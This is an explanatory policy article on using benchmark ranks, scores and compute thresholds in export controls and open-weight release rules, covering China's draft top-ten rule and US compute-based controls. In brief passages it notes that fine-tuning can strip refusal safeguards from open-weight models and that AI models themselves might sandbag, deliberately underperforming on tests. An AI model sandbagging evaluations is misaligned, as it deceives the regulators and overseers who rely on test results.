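# Benchmark-based capability thresholds in export controls and open-weight release rules

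## Background: model weights, export controls and benchmark scores

A capability threshold applies a legal rule only to AI models that perform above a set level in tests. Governments have begun to write such thresholds into laws on who may export AI models or publish them for anyone to download. China's draft export catalogue of October 2026, for example, would restrict models that rank in the world's top ten on public evaluations. Most earlier rules are based instead on the amount of computation used to train a model. That amount is easier to determine, but it is only a rough guide to the abilities that worry governments, whether they fear a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a rival state's lead.

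### Model weights and why publication is final

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's answers. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and modify it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and code are public. Otherwise, the developer usually keeps the weights on its own computers and offers the model as an online service, which customers use through a chat window or a programming interface (API) that connects to their own software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose weights, data and code are all publicly available.

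A company that runs a model as a service can monitor how customers use it, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. It loses these controls over a model once it publishes the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new examples, can also remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Microsoft (2026), in a letter that argues against prohibiting open weights, acknowledges that the developer loses control of them on release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

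Open weights still have large benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, and an organisation with sensitive records can run it without sending them to another company. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, weighed the options in 2024 and warned in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment to more permissive countries.

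Releasing a dangerous model's weights is still a much harder mistake to correct than withholding a harmless model's, because a regulator can allow a release later but nobody can recall published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. It also describes Z.AI's staged release of its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered it as an online service, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A legal threshold on weights has to apply before that last step.

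### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires permission, called a licence, to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Technical parameters determine which items are listed. For instance, a rule might cover machine tools only if they cut to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The maker of a less precise machine can then usually export it without a licence.

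In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the main export control list for commercial items. Each entry has a five-character code and describes a type of item and its technical parameters, according to BIS's guidance for exporters, *Classify your item*. In the code 4A001, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment and components. Whether an item that matches an entry needs a licence also depends on the country of destination, the end user and the end use, as a BIS brochure explains. Items that fit no entry are classified as EAR99 and mostly need no licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

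An exporter can ask the manufacturer for the classification code, work it out alone or request an official classification. Exporters can work it out alone because a technical parameter is normally a property of the item. A machine tool's tolerance, for example, does not depend on what other firms sell. The same is true of training compute and of a fixed score on a fixed test. A product's place in a ranking, however, depends on what else is on the market that day, so an exporter cannot determine it from the product alone.

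Posting model weights on a public website makes them available in every country at once, so a rule that requires a licence to export weights in effect requires one to publish them, unless the law exempts published material.

### Score, rank and relative lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that advised the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to anyone above it. US law applies more scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. It also limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check by testing the product itself.

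A compute threshold is a set number of operations used to train a model, such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). In the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares, every duty is triggered by training compute, not by how people run the model afterwards.

A capability threshold can take three forms. A score threshold is a fixed score on a test or index. A rank threshold is a position in a ranking, such as the top ten. A relative threshold depends on a comparison with another model, such as the best open-weight one.

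Suppose five models, A to E, score 70, 64, 58, 51 and 42 out of 100 on some index, and only D has open weights. A rule for models that score 65 or more covers only A. A rule for the top two covers A and B. A rule for every model that scores higher than the best open-weight model, here D, covers A, B and C. The table shows which models each rule would cover if all five were much weaker or much stronger.

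| Rule | Field as described | Every score 30 points lower | Every score 25 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 65 or more | A | none | A, B, C, D, E |
| Top two | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Above the best open-weight model | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The rank threshold always restricts the top two models, whatever their scores. In the weak field it restricts B, which has only 34 points. In the strong field it leaves C unrestricted at 83 points, more than A had in the original field. A model's status can also change when the model itself has not. If a newcomer scores 75, B drops to third place and its developer is allowed to publish its weights. If the newcomer is later removed from the ranking, B returns to the top two, but its weights are already on computers around the world.

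A relative threshold depends on which models are already public. If A's developer published its weights, perhaps from a country without the rule, the threshold would rise to 70 and cover no one. One reason to want this is that policymakers often ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and technologies already pose, and a model no better than one already in circulation may add little. Bengio and colleagues object that small additions can each look acceptable and still compound into a large one. Tse and colleagues instead compare releases with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them would get a standard evaluation, and one well below them would get a lighter check.

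Compute thresholds can also be fixed or moving. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models each kind would cover. About 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations at the time of writing, and the paper forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Under its median forecast, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could manage that number, but the threshold would rise as the largest training run grew, exempting new models as large as those it once covered.

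### Benchmarks, indices and their faults

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

An aggregate index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. The version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Bengio and colleagues reproduced used 39 benchmarks.

Each version of an index has its own list of benchmarks and its own rule for how much each one counts. Scores from different versions may not be comparable, so a law that specifies a score would also have to specify the version.

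A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them, even though the models may still differ in capability.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises the model's score without improving its ability, just as seeing a leaked exam raises a student's score.

Saturation is common, though how common depends on how it is measured. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divides the score gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard by the gap's standard error, the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On a 400-question test where the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index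 is about 0.95. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high.

They deliberately use a large standard error, treating 400 questions as if there were only 20, the square root of 400. With all 400 counted, the same example gives about 0.38. When they made that change across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The finding that "nearly half are saturated" is therefore less firm than it sounds. The example also shows a problem for rank thresholds, because even with all 400 questions the gap between first and fifth place is no larger than its standard error.

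Developers also stop reporting tests that no longer make their models look good or set them apart. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. A law that had set its threshold by MMLU score would now have no published figure for some of the models it was meant to cover. New tests can replace the old ones, but according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), building and checking them takes so much time and money that it is hard to keep pace with the models.

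### What a legal threshold needs from its measure

A measure that decides whether a developer may publish weights must be knowable to the regulator and the developer before release, give the same answer to different assessors, stay stable over time, track the harm the rule addresses, and be hard to manipulate. Most of these requirements come from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which compared compute with capability tests, and from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Heim and Koessler preferred compute as a low-effort first filter and would then use capability tests to help decide what precautions a model needs.

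A compute threshold can be applied earlier than a benchmark threshold, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can get test results only once there is a model to test. A rule on releasing weights has to apply before they are published, so a leaderboard that ranks only publicly available models will rank an open-weight model too late.

It is hard to get assessors to agree on a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and that researchers disagree about what makes a test adequate. They think outsiders can check compute more easily, because the companies that rent out the computers could confirm the figure. *The California Report* suggests that capabilities are easier to check, because outsiders can repeat a capability test but would need to monitor a developer's computers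 to verify its compute. Practice so far supports this doubt about compute, since regulators in the three jurisdictions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines rely on figures that developers report themselves.

A stable threshold can still be revised. *The California Report* recommends that lawmakers be able to change both the value and the metric as the technology changes. The stability requirement rules out a change in a model's legal status that nobody in government decided on, such as one that occurs because the publisher of an index replaced a benchmark or a competitor's model scored higher.

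Capability tests are a better guide to harm than compute is, if they test the right thing. Heim and Koessler consider capability closer to risk than compute, though still a proxy. NTIA cautions that restrictions based on specific benchmarks may miss important risks such as sexual abuse imagery, which people make with image models far below the minimum size in the US definition of a dual-use model. For open-weight models, the ability that matters is what a skilled team can draw out by fine-tuning, which the released model's score may understate. The choice of test also depends on which harm the lawmaker wants to prevent. A model's rank is close to what matters for preserving a national lead, but it hardly matters for keeping a weapon recipe out of circulation.

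Manipulation usually means inflating a score, and contamination has the same effect, whether or not it is deliberate. Under a rank threshold, one model's inflated score can push a stronger model out of the restricted group. But a rule that restricts high-scoring models also gives a developer who wants to publish a model a reason to make it score low. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and Heim and Koessler warn that both companies and the models themselves could do it. A company can also choose which tests to run and stay out of rankings that depend on voluntary entry.

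## China's draft export catalogue: restricting models ranked in the world's top ten

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that its Ministry of Commerce has revised repeatedly since 2001. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 edition, which has two parts. The first lists technologies that nobody may export. The second is much longer and lists restricted technologies, which in practice companies need a licence to export.

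On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026) lists 23 in artificial intelligence, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Fourteen would go into the prohibited part and 26 into the restricted part, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). One of the restricted items contains the top-ten rule for AI models.

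A technology outside the catalogue may still need permission under a separate law. *AI Companies Going Global (3)* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, explains that China runs two overlapping systems. The catalogue is part of the system for technology trade. The other system is based on the Export Control Law and covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civil and military uses.

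### Three tests for a large model

The list of technologies is in Annex 1 of the announcement, where item 266504X covers the most powerful AI models. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a guide that goes through the annex item by item, gives three tests. A model needs to meet only one of them to count as restricted:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
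- its capability has reached "a globally leading level" (达到全球领先水平).

According to Token Runner, a note in the annex defines a model as being at a globally leading level if it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Accounts of this note differ on whether it counts global call volume (the amount of text that customers process with a model) as well as evaluations. Token Runner's account mentions only evaluations. The difference would matter because cheap models can attract heavy use without being the most capable. Song's *Top Five in the World Again* (2026) reports that Chinese models took the top five places by call volume in the week of 5 to 11 October on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

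The compute and parameter tests use fixed numbers that a developer can check against its own records. The compute threshold, 10^26, first appeared in American rules. The rank test matters only for models below both numbers. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to Zhu and Jiang's *Model Breakthroughs Alone Cannot Build a Large AI Industry* (2026). A model of that size would meet the parameter test whatever its rank.

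Song gives the size of Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese developer StepFun, as 600 billion parameters, of which it uses 27 billion for each token, or word fragment. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. On that estimate, a model with 27 billion active parameters would reach 10^26 operations only after about 617 trillion tokens, many times what developers have usually reported. The rank test is meant to catch models built this way, which could be very capable and still stay below both fixed thresholds, even though later stages of training would add something to the total.

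Other AI items in the draft also have numerical limits. Token Runner lists a restriction on systems of AI agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. Another item covers the technology of computing clusters with more than 10,000 accelerator chips. An engineer could check these limits, but not a rank, by examining the system.

The draft would also control some models because of their training data, whatever their capability. It would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. It would restrict the export of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, regardless of their size, according to *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

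### What a company must do to publish weights

Before publishing a new model's weights, a developer must itself decide whether the model matches an item in the annex. In an interview that CCTV News published as *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Revision of the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said exporters have this duty.

If the model matches, the developer must register before exporting it. This duty took effect on 16 October, while the rest of the announcement was still a proposal, and covers exports already under way on that date. It lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Registration gives the ministry information about exports without requiring its approval, a difference from licensing that Token Runner stresses.

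The announcement requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses a Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Publishing weights fits the licensing case best, since an open licence permits people in every country to use the model. The registration form fits less well because companies must enter the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value of the export. A public download has no known recipient or single destination, and its price is usually zero.

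Once the revised catalogue is in force, a company will need a licence to export a restricted model. The ministry promises to grant these licences automatically for new open-source releases. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Catalogue*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the ministry as calling this "即报即出", roughly "export as soon as you file". The catalogue will not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin's *China Restricts or Prohibits Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports the same distinction between existing and future open models.

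The table sets out the ministry's answers for a model that meets one of the three tests.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the revised catalogue |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
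| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

Under the ministry's general principle, controls apply when restricted technology leaves China. An API customer receives only the model's answers, but installing the model on a customer's servers hands over the weights. The exemption for lightweight versions is hard to reconcile with this principle, because a model that runs on a foreign user's phone or laptop has also left China. The spokesperson did not say how small or weak a version must be to count as lightweight.

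Under this procedure, the rank test would determine whether a developer has to apply for a licence to publish weights. The ministry intends to grant these licences almost at once, so the test would not stop anyone from publishing. A company that gives its weights to one foreign customer must go through the slower, ordinary procedure, even though a contract can bind that customer and published weights cannot be recalled. This difference in treatment is hard to defend on risk alone, but the ministry says it wants to support open-source development.

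Automatic licensing still gives the ministry a filing before each new release is published, which a full exemption would not. If the ministry later decided that open releases had become too dangerous, it could also end the automatic treatment without changing the definition of a restricted model.

### The first registrations

Late on 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. English-language coverage made it sound as if the companies had been given permission. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translated the post as saying that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", whereas the Chinese text describes them completing a formality and then carrying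 out their plans.

MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. Neither MiniMax nor DeepSeek had answered Reuters' questions when the first English reports appeared, so the evidence for DeepSeek is the post itself. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreign customers were using DeepSeek's models long before October.

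The registrations suggest that the procedure can be quick. They give little information about the rank test, because neither Yuyuan Tantian nor MiniMax explained which item or test the models met. A company unsure of its position might also register as a precaution, since registering takes little effort. The ministry has not named any model it considers to be in the top ten.

### Which ranking counts

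Many organisations rank AI models, and they test different abilities. In Token Runner's version, the note refers to mainstream public evaluations without naming any. The announcement and the spokesperson's answers don't name any either. A company could reasonably read the rule as covering a model in the top ten of any well-known ranking, of most of them, or of a combined ranking.

Chinese regulators have used similar wording before. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's listing guideline for large-model companies, developers that want to sell shares before they have much revenue must argue that they have a technical lead. The evidence includes their rankings over the past year in mainstream evaluations in China and abroad. The vague wording does little harm there because the exchange also weighs model size, safety, research record and other factors. Under the export catalogue, a ranking alone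 could make a model restricted. The two rules also give developers conflicting incentives, since a company that advertises a top-ten place to investors will find it hard to tell the commerce ministry that its model ranks lower.

Two rankings from a research group at the University of Hong Kong show how much depends on the choice of benchmark. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, ranked models on questions that combine text and images. *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, from the same group, ranked them on competition problems. Newer models have long since overtaken those listed, but a current list would raise the same difficulties.

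Two Chinese models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Qwen 3, are in the top ten for multimodal reasoning. Four are in the top ten for olympiad problems: Qwen 3, Step R1-V-Mini, GLM-Z1-Air and SenseNova V6. The rule would cover all five of these models if a place on either list were enough, but only Qwen 3 if a model had to be on both.

### Variants and ties

Rankings often list one model several times, such as with and without a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Export law has to regulate the weights, which may be the same for both entries. Qwen 3's thinking mode, for example, ranked seventh on the olympiad list, and its ordinary mode ranked eleventh. On the multimodal list, the ordinary mode ranked tenth and the thinking mode seventeenth. Qwen 3 is therefore in the top ten on both lists only if its higher-ranked mode is counted on each.

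Repeated entries also push other models out of the top ten. On the multimodal list, GPT-5 and Doubao 1.5 Pro each fill two of the first ten places, which leaves eight different models. Giving each model one place would move three Chinese models, Kimi-k1.5, SenseNova V6 and Step R1-V-Mini, up into a tie for ninth. The "top ten" would then contain eleven models, five of them Chinese instead of two.

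Ties can expand the group further. Jiang and colleagues give tied models the same place but count each one, so two models tied for fourth are followed by one in sixth. Some rankings number the next model fifth instead. With that numbering, the first ten places on the multimodal list would hold 16 entries. The table shows how many Chinese models each reading would restrict.

| Reading of "top ten" | Chinese models restricted |
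|---|---|
| Multimodal list as published | 2 |
| Multimodal list, one place per model | 5 |
| Olympiad list as published | 4 |
| Either list as published | 5 |
| Both lists as published | 1 |

Scores near the cut-off are also close. The tenth-ranked model on the multimodal list has an accuracy of 81, and the three models just below it have 80. A slightly different set of questions could easily reverse their order.

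Under the present procedure, the exporter has to answer these questions first. The ministry invites companies with difficulties to consult it, but has not explained how it would resolve a disagreement about a model's rank. A company planning an open release has little reason to dispute the ranking, because it can just file. A company that licenses its weights to foreign customers has more to gain from finding a reputable ranking that places its model outside the top ten.

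Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng law firm, took part in discussions of an earlier version of the draft. They told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting some of the AI items to match developments in the industry, and that the published draft included many of the companies' suggestions. Their remaining concern was whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

### Ranking a model before its release

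Public rankings normally omit models that nobody outside the developer has used. If the note requires an actual rank, a developer that publishes a model's weights on the day it announces the model exports it before it is ranked. By the time an evaluator ranks it, the weights are public and the exclusion for public technology applies. On this reading, the rank test would never apply to the first release of an open-weight model unless the developer had let others test it beforehand.

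A developer that starts with an online service and publishes the weights later, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, might need a licence that it could have avoided by publishing everything at once. The delay gives evaluators time to rank the model, so a strong one might enter the top ten while its weights are still private. With automatic licensing the burden is small, but developers still have an incentive to release models less carefully.

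The ministry could avoid this by asking for an estimated rank. The developer would run the benchmarks itself and compare its scores with published results. This could work for a test with public questions and a fixed scoring rule, but not for a ranking based on users' votes, which do not exist until users have tried the model. The estimate would also depend on the developer's own scores and its choice of settings.

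The ministry would also have to decide which version of a model to rank. If it ranks only the version that leaves China, a company could avoid the restriction by exporting a smaller or slightly weakened version. If it gives every version the rank of the strongest one, it needs a way to decide when two sets of weights are versions of the same model.

### Entering and leaving control

Because the test applies at the time of export, the same weights can need an export licence one day and not the next. Suppose a Chinese developer keeps its weights private but licenses them abroad. Its model has 1 trillion parameters, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and ranks tenth on a list that everyone accepts. If a bank in Singapore asks on Monday for a copy to run on its own servers, the developer needs an export licence to supply it.

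Suppose an American company releases a stronger model and a Chinese model drops from tenth place to eleventh. Under the draft catalogue, the Chinese developer could then send the same file to a hospital in Brazil without a licence. If the publisher of the ranking later removes an old model that is no longer on sale, the Chinese model returns to tenth place and the next customer's copy needs a licence again.

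Chinese controls would therefore depend partly on what foreign companies release. Every strong American model that enters the rankings can push a Chinese model out of the top ten. If American companies kept their best models private, Chinese models would rank higher and more of them would need licences, even if none had improved.

Model rankings can change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's capability index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since first place changes this often, tenth place probably does too.

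A model's rank can easily change during a contract to install and maintain it on a customer's servers. The company may sign in January, deliver the weights in March and send an improved version in June, and the model may have a different rank each time. The temporary registration rule covers exports that are under way, but the ministry has not said which of these dates counts as the time of export for the rank test.

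### The ministry's reasons and the objections

The ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. In the interview that CCTV News published, its spokesperson said that other major economies also control such technologies. The spokesperson defended the AI items mainly on safety grounds, arguing that programs that write and vary malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and that criminals or other hostile groups might obtain them.

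That argument supports some items better than others. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, both of which address the danger directly. The top-ten rule covers general capability, which may include hacking ability, but the rule does not measure that ability. It fits better with the aim of preserving a national lead. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) interprets the proposal as a limit on transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington.

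The spokesperson also promised to adjust the list as technology develops and to remove items that are no longer advanced. The rank test partly does this without any action by the ministry, since older models drop out of the top ten as better ones overtake them. The compute and parameter thresholds stay fixed until the ministries raise them. As models grow, more of them will pass 10^26 operations or 2 trillion parameters and need licences, including some that are far from the best. The previous revision was in July 2025, fifteen months before this proposal, and revisions at that pace would be much slower than changes in the rankings.

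Yuyuan Tantian defends the numerical tests by arguing that companies need objective criteria and should not have to guess what the regulator thinks. This is a good argument for the compute and parameter tests but a weak one for the rank test, because a company still has to guess which ranking the regulator means.

Critics worry mostly about trade. ChinaTechNews describes concern that the rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to take their models overseas, while foreign developers are adopting them as a cheaper alternative to American ones. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that foreign companies' access to key technologies could suffer. The draft's treatment of APIs and open-source releases addresses much of this concern, but it helps less when a foreign bank or hospital wants a private copy of a closed model because it cannot send its records to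 an outside service. Those customers would have to wait for an ordinary licence, and under the rank test they might not know in advance whether they needed one.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October, and China Briefing still described the controls as proposed on 2 November. The announcement asked for comments on the technical indicators as well as the list, so the final text could define the rank test more precisely. For example, the ministries could publish their own dated list of the top ten every three months, with one place for each set of weights, a rule for ties and a fixed method for estimating the rank of an unreleased model. A company would then know its position for the whole quarter, because new leaderboard entries would not change anyone's legal duties until officials issued the next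 list.

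## US export rules based on computing measures, from supercomputers to the 10^26 line

The United States used computing measures in its export rules long before those rules covered AI. In the 1990s, a computer's calculated speed determined whether it needed an export licence. In January 2025, the US adopted a similar measure for model weights, based on the number of operations used in training. The computer controls lasted long enough to show how well a fixed threshold works when the technology improves every year.

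### Licensing computers by their speed

The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes two kinds of high-performance computer: a single large machine, usually called a supercomputer, and a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. Officials rated these machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which an engineer can calculate from the design. A higher figure means more raw speed in principle. But *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits government programmes for Congress, pointed out that the figure does not give a machine's actual performance on a particular application.

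Successive presidents raised the speed above which an exporter needed a licence.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | Exports it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 | Most destinations |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Most destinations |
| December 2000 | 28,000 | Countries of concern |
| Late 2001 | 85,000 | Countries such as China, India and Russia |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Countries such as China, India and Russia |

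The 2002 threshold was 95 times the 1996 one, so it doubled about every eleven months on average. This comparison is rough because the rules also varied by country and buyer. But for the countries that worried officials most, the threshold rose nearly sevenfold between December 2000 and January 2002.

The usual reason for raising the threshold was that foreign buyers could already get faster machines. Before the 2002 increase, the Bush administration told Congress that computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon flood the market, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. The administration argued that foreign firms would sell such systems if American firms did not, and presented evidence that countries could link many small computers into a system as powerful as a supercomputer.

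GAO concluded that the increases "were not adequately justified". Its *Export Controls* (2002) observed that the administration's report had concentrated on how available the computers were. After an increase in July 1999, GAO had also criticized the government for not saying which security interests it was protecting at each performance level, or how countries of military concern could benefit from the computers. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* (1999) did list the performance of machines then on sale and the levels that supported military applications, which is the kind of comparison a threshold aimed at harm would need.

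The wide availability of hardware can show that a control has stopped working, but not the level of computing power at which the danger begins. Officials moved the threshold above whatever was widely on sale, so they were in effect using a relative threshold and updating it by hand.

### Clusters and the change of measure

A buyer could also get around the threshold without breaking the rule, by building a cluster from components that fell below it. In December 2000, exporters needed a licence to send a computer above 28,000 MTOPS to a country of concern, but GAO reported that people had already built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was by then an "outdated and invalid" way to set a threshold, so raising it to 70,000 would not have solved the problem.

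Two years earlier, GAO had asked the government to consider other approaches, such as judging each computer by the highest performance its owner could upgrade it to, or requiring physical changes that would prevent upgrades. According to GAO, the Commerce and Defense Departments studied a few alternatives but neither of these, and planned no further action. Model weights raise a similar problem, because fine-tuning can give a model abilities it lacked when a regulator tested it.

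In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraflops. The measure adds up the peak speeds of a computer's processors on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind common in scientific work. Each speed is first multiplied by 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, or by 0.3 for any other processor. A computer with 1,000 ordinary processors, each capable of 10 billion operations a second, has a raw speed of 10 teraflops and a rating of 3 weighted teraflops. The new threshold for countries such as China was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

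The change answered some of the technical criticism, but it came more than five years after the experts had called the old measure invalid. It also did not settle the purpose of the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's explanation still fell short of what a 1998 defence law required. Throughout this period, officials found it much easier to change the threshold than to change the measure or explain what the threshold protected.

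### The 2025 control on model weights

An October 2023 executive order introduced the figure of 10^26 operations into US policy, requiring developers to report training runs above it. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS used the same figure in an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered advanced chips and created the first US export control on model weights.

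The control, coded 4E091 (the E stands for technology), covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the total included training done after pre-training. Developers needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved applications for 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and refused the rest.

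An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country keep controlled weights in most other countries if the data centre met strict security standards. These included storing the weights on dedicated devices and limiting how fast data could leave through any interface, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule was therefore partly a security requirement for companies that wanted to serve customers from data centres abroad.

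The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained outside the United States on chips subject to US export controls. Since most advanced chips depend on American technology, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that few advanced closed models anywhere would fall outside it. The law firm doubted that BIS could enforce the rule abroad, or that foreign developers would know about it.

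BIS chose 10^26 because it expected the next generation of models to be more dangerous. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) quotes a leaked draft from December 2024, which predicted that models of this size would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security, such as non-experts building weapons of mass destruction. The draft noted that no closed model was yet thought to have passed the threshold, so officials were predicting what such models could do and had no test results to support the number.

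The draft exempted open-weight models on the grounds that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The exemption therefore depended partly on a judgement about capability, which could have changed if open models had caught up.

### How the rule measured "less powerful"

Under a second exemption, the draft would have required no licence for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", because a licence for a model's weights protects little if anyone can download a better one.

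The final rule judged how "powerful" a model was by its training compute, not by any test of ability. Using benchmark scores instead would have created the first capability threshold in US export law for weights. Gibson Dunn records that BIS had decided training compute was a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. According to ArentFox Schiff, the control list entry exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model.

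The rule thus combined a fixed threshold with a relative one. The table shows how the two would have worked together.

| Operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model | Closed models that would need a licence |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 operations or more |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 or more |
| 10^27 | 10^27 or more |

Suppose the open-weight model in the first row matched the best closed models on every test. Its developer would have published abilities that the rule was still meant to keep secret, yet the exemption would have covered no closed model above 10^26 operations, because all of them had used more compute than the open model. In the third row, by contrast, an inefficient open model trained with 10^27 operations would have exempted every closed model trained with less, including much better ones.

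Another difficulty is that an efficient new open model could lower the threshold if "most advanced" means most capable. For example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt while the most capable open model had used 3 × 10^26. If someone then published a more capable open model trained with only 1.5 × 10^26, the closed model would need a licence again, even though stronger weights had just become public. Reading "most advanced" as "trained with the most compute" avoids this result but departs from the ordinary meaning of "advanced".

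A company also needed to know how much compute another developer had used, and developers often keep that figure private. According to ArentFox Schiff, companies could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification. In practice the government would have had to maintain an official figure for the leading open-weight model.

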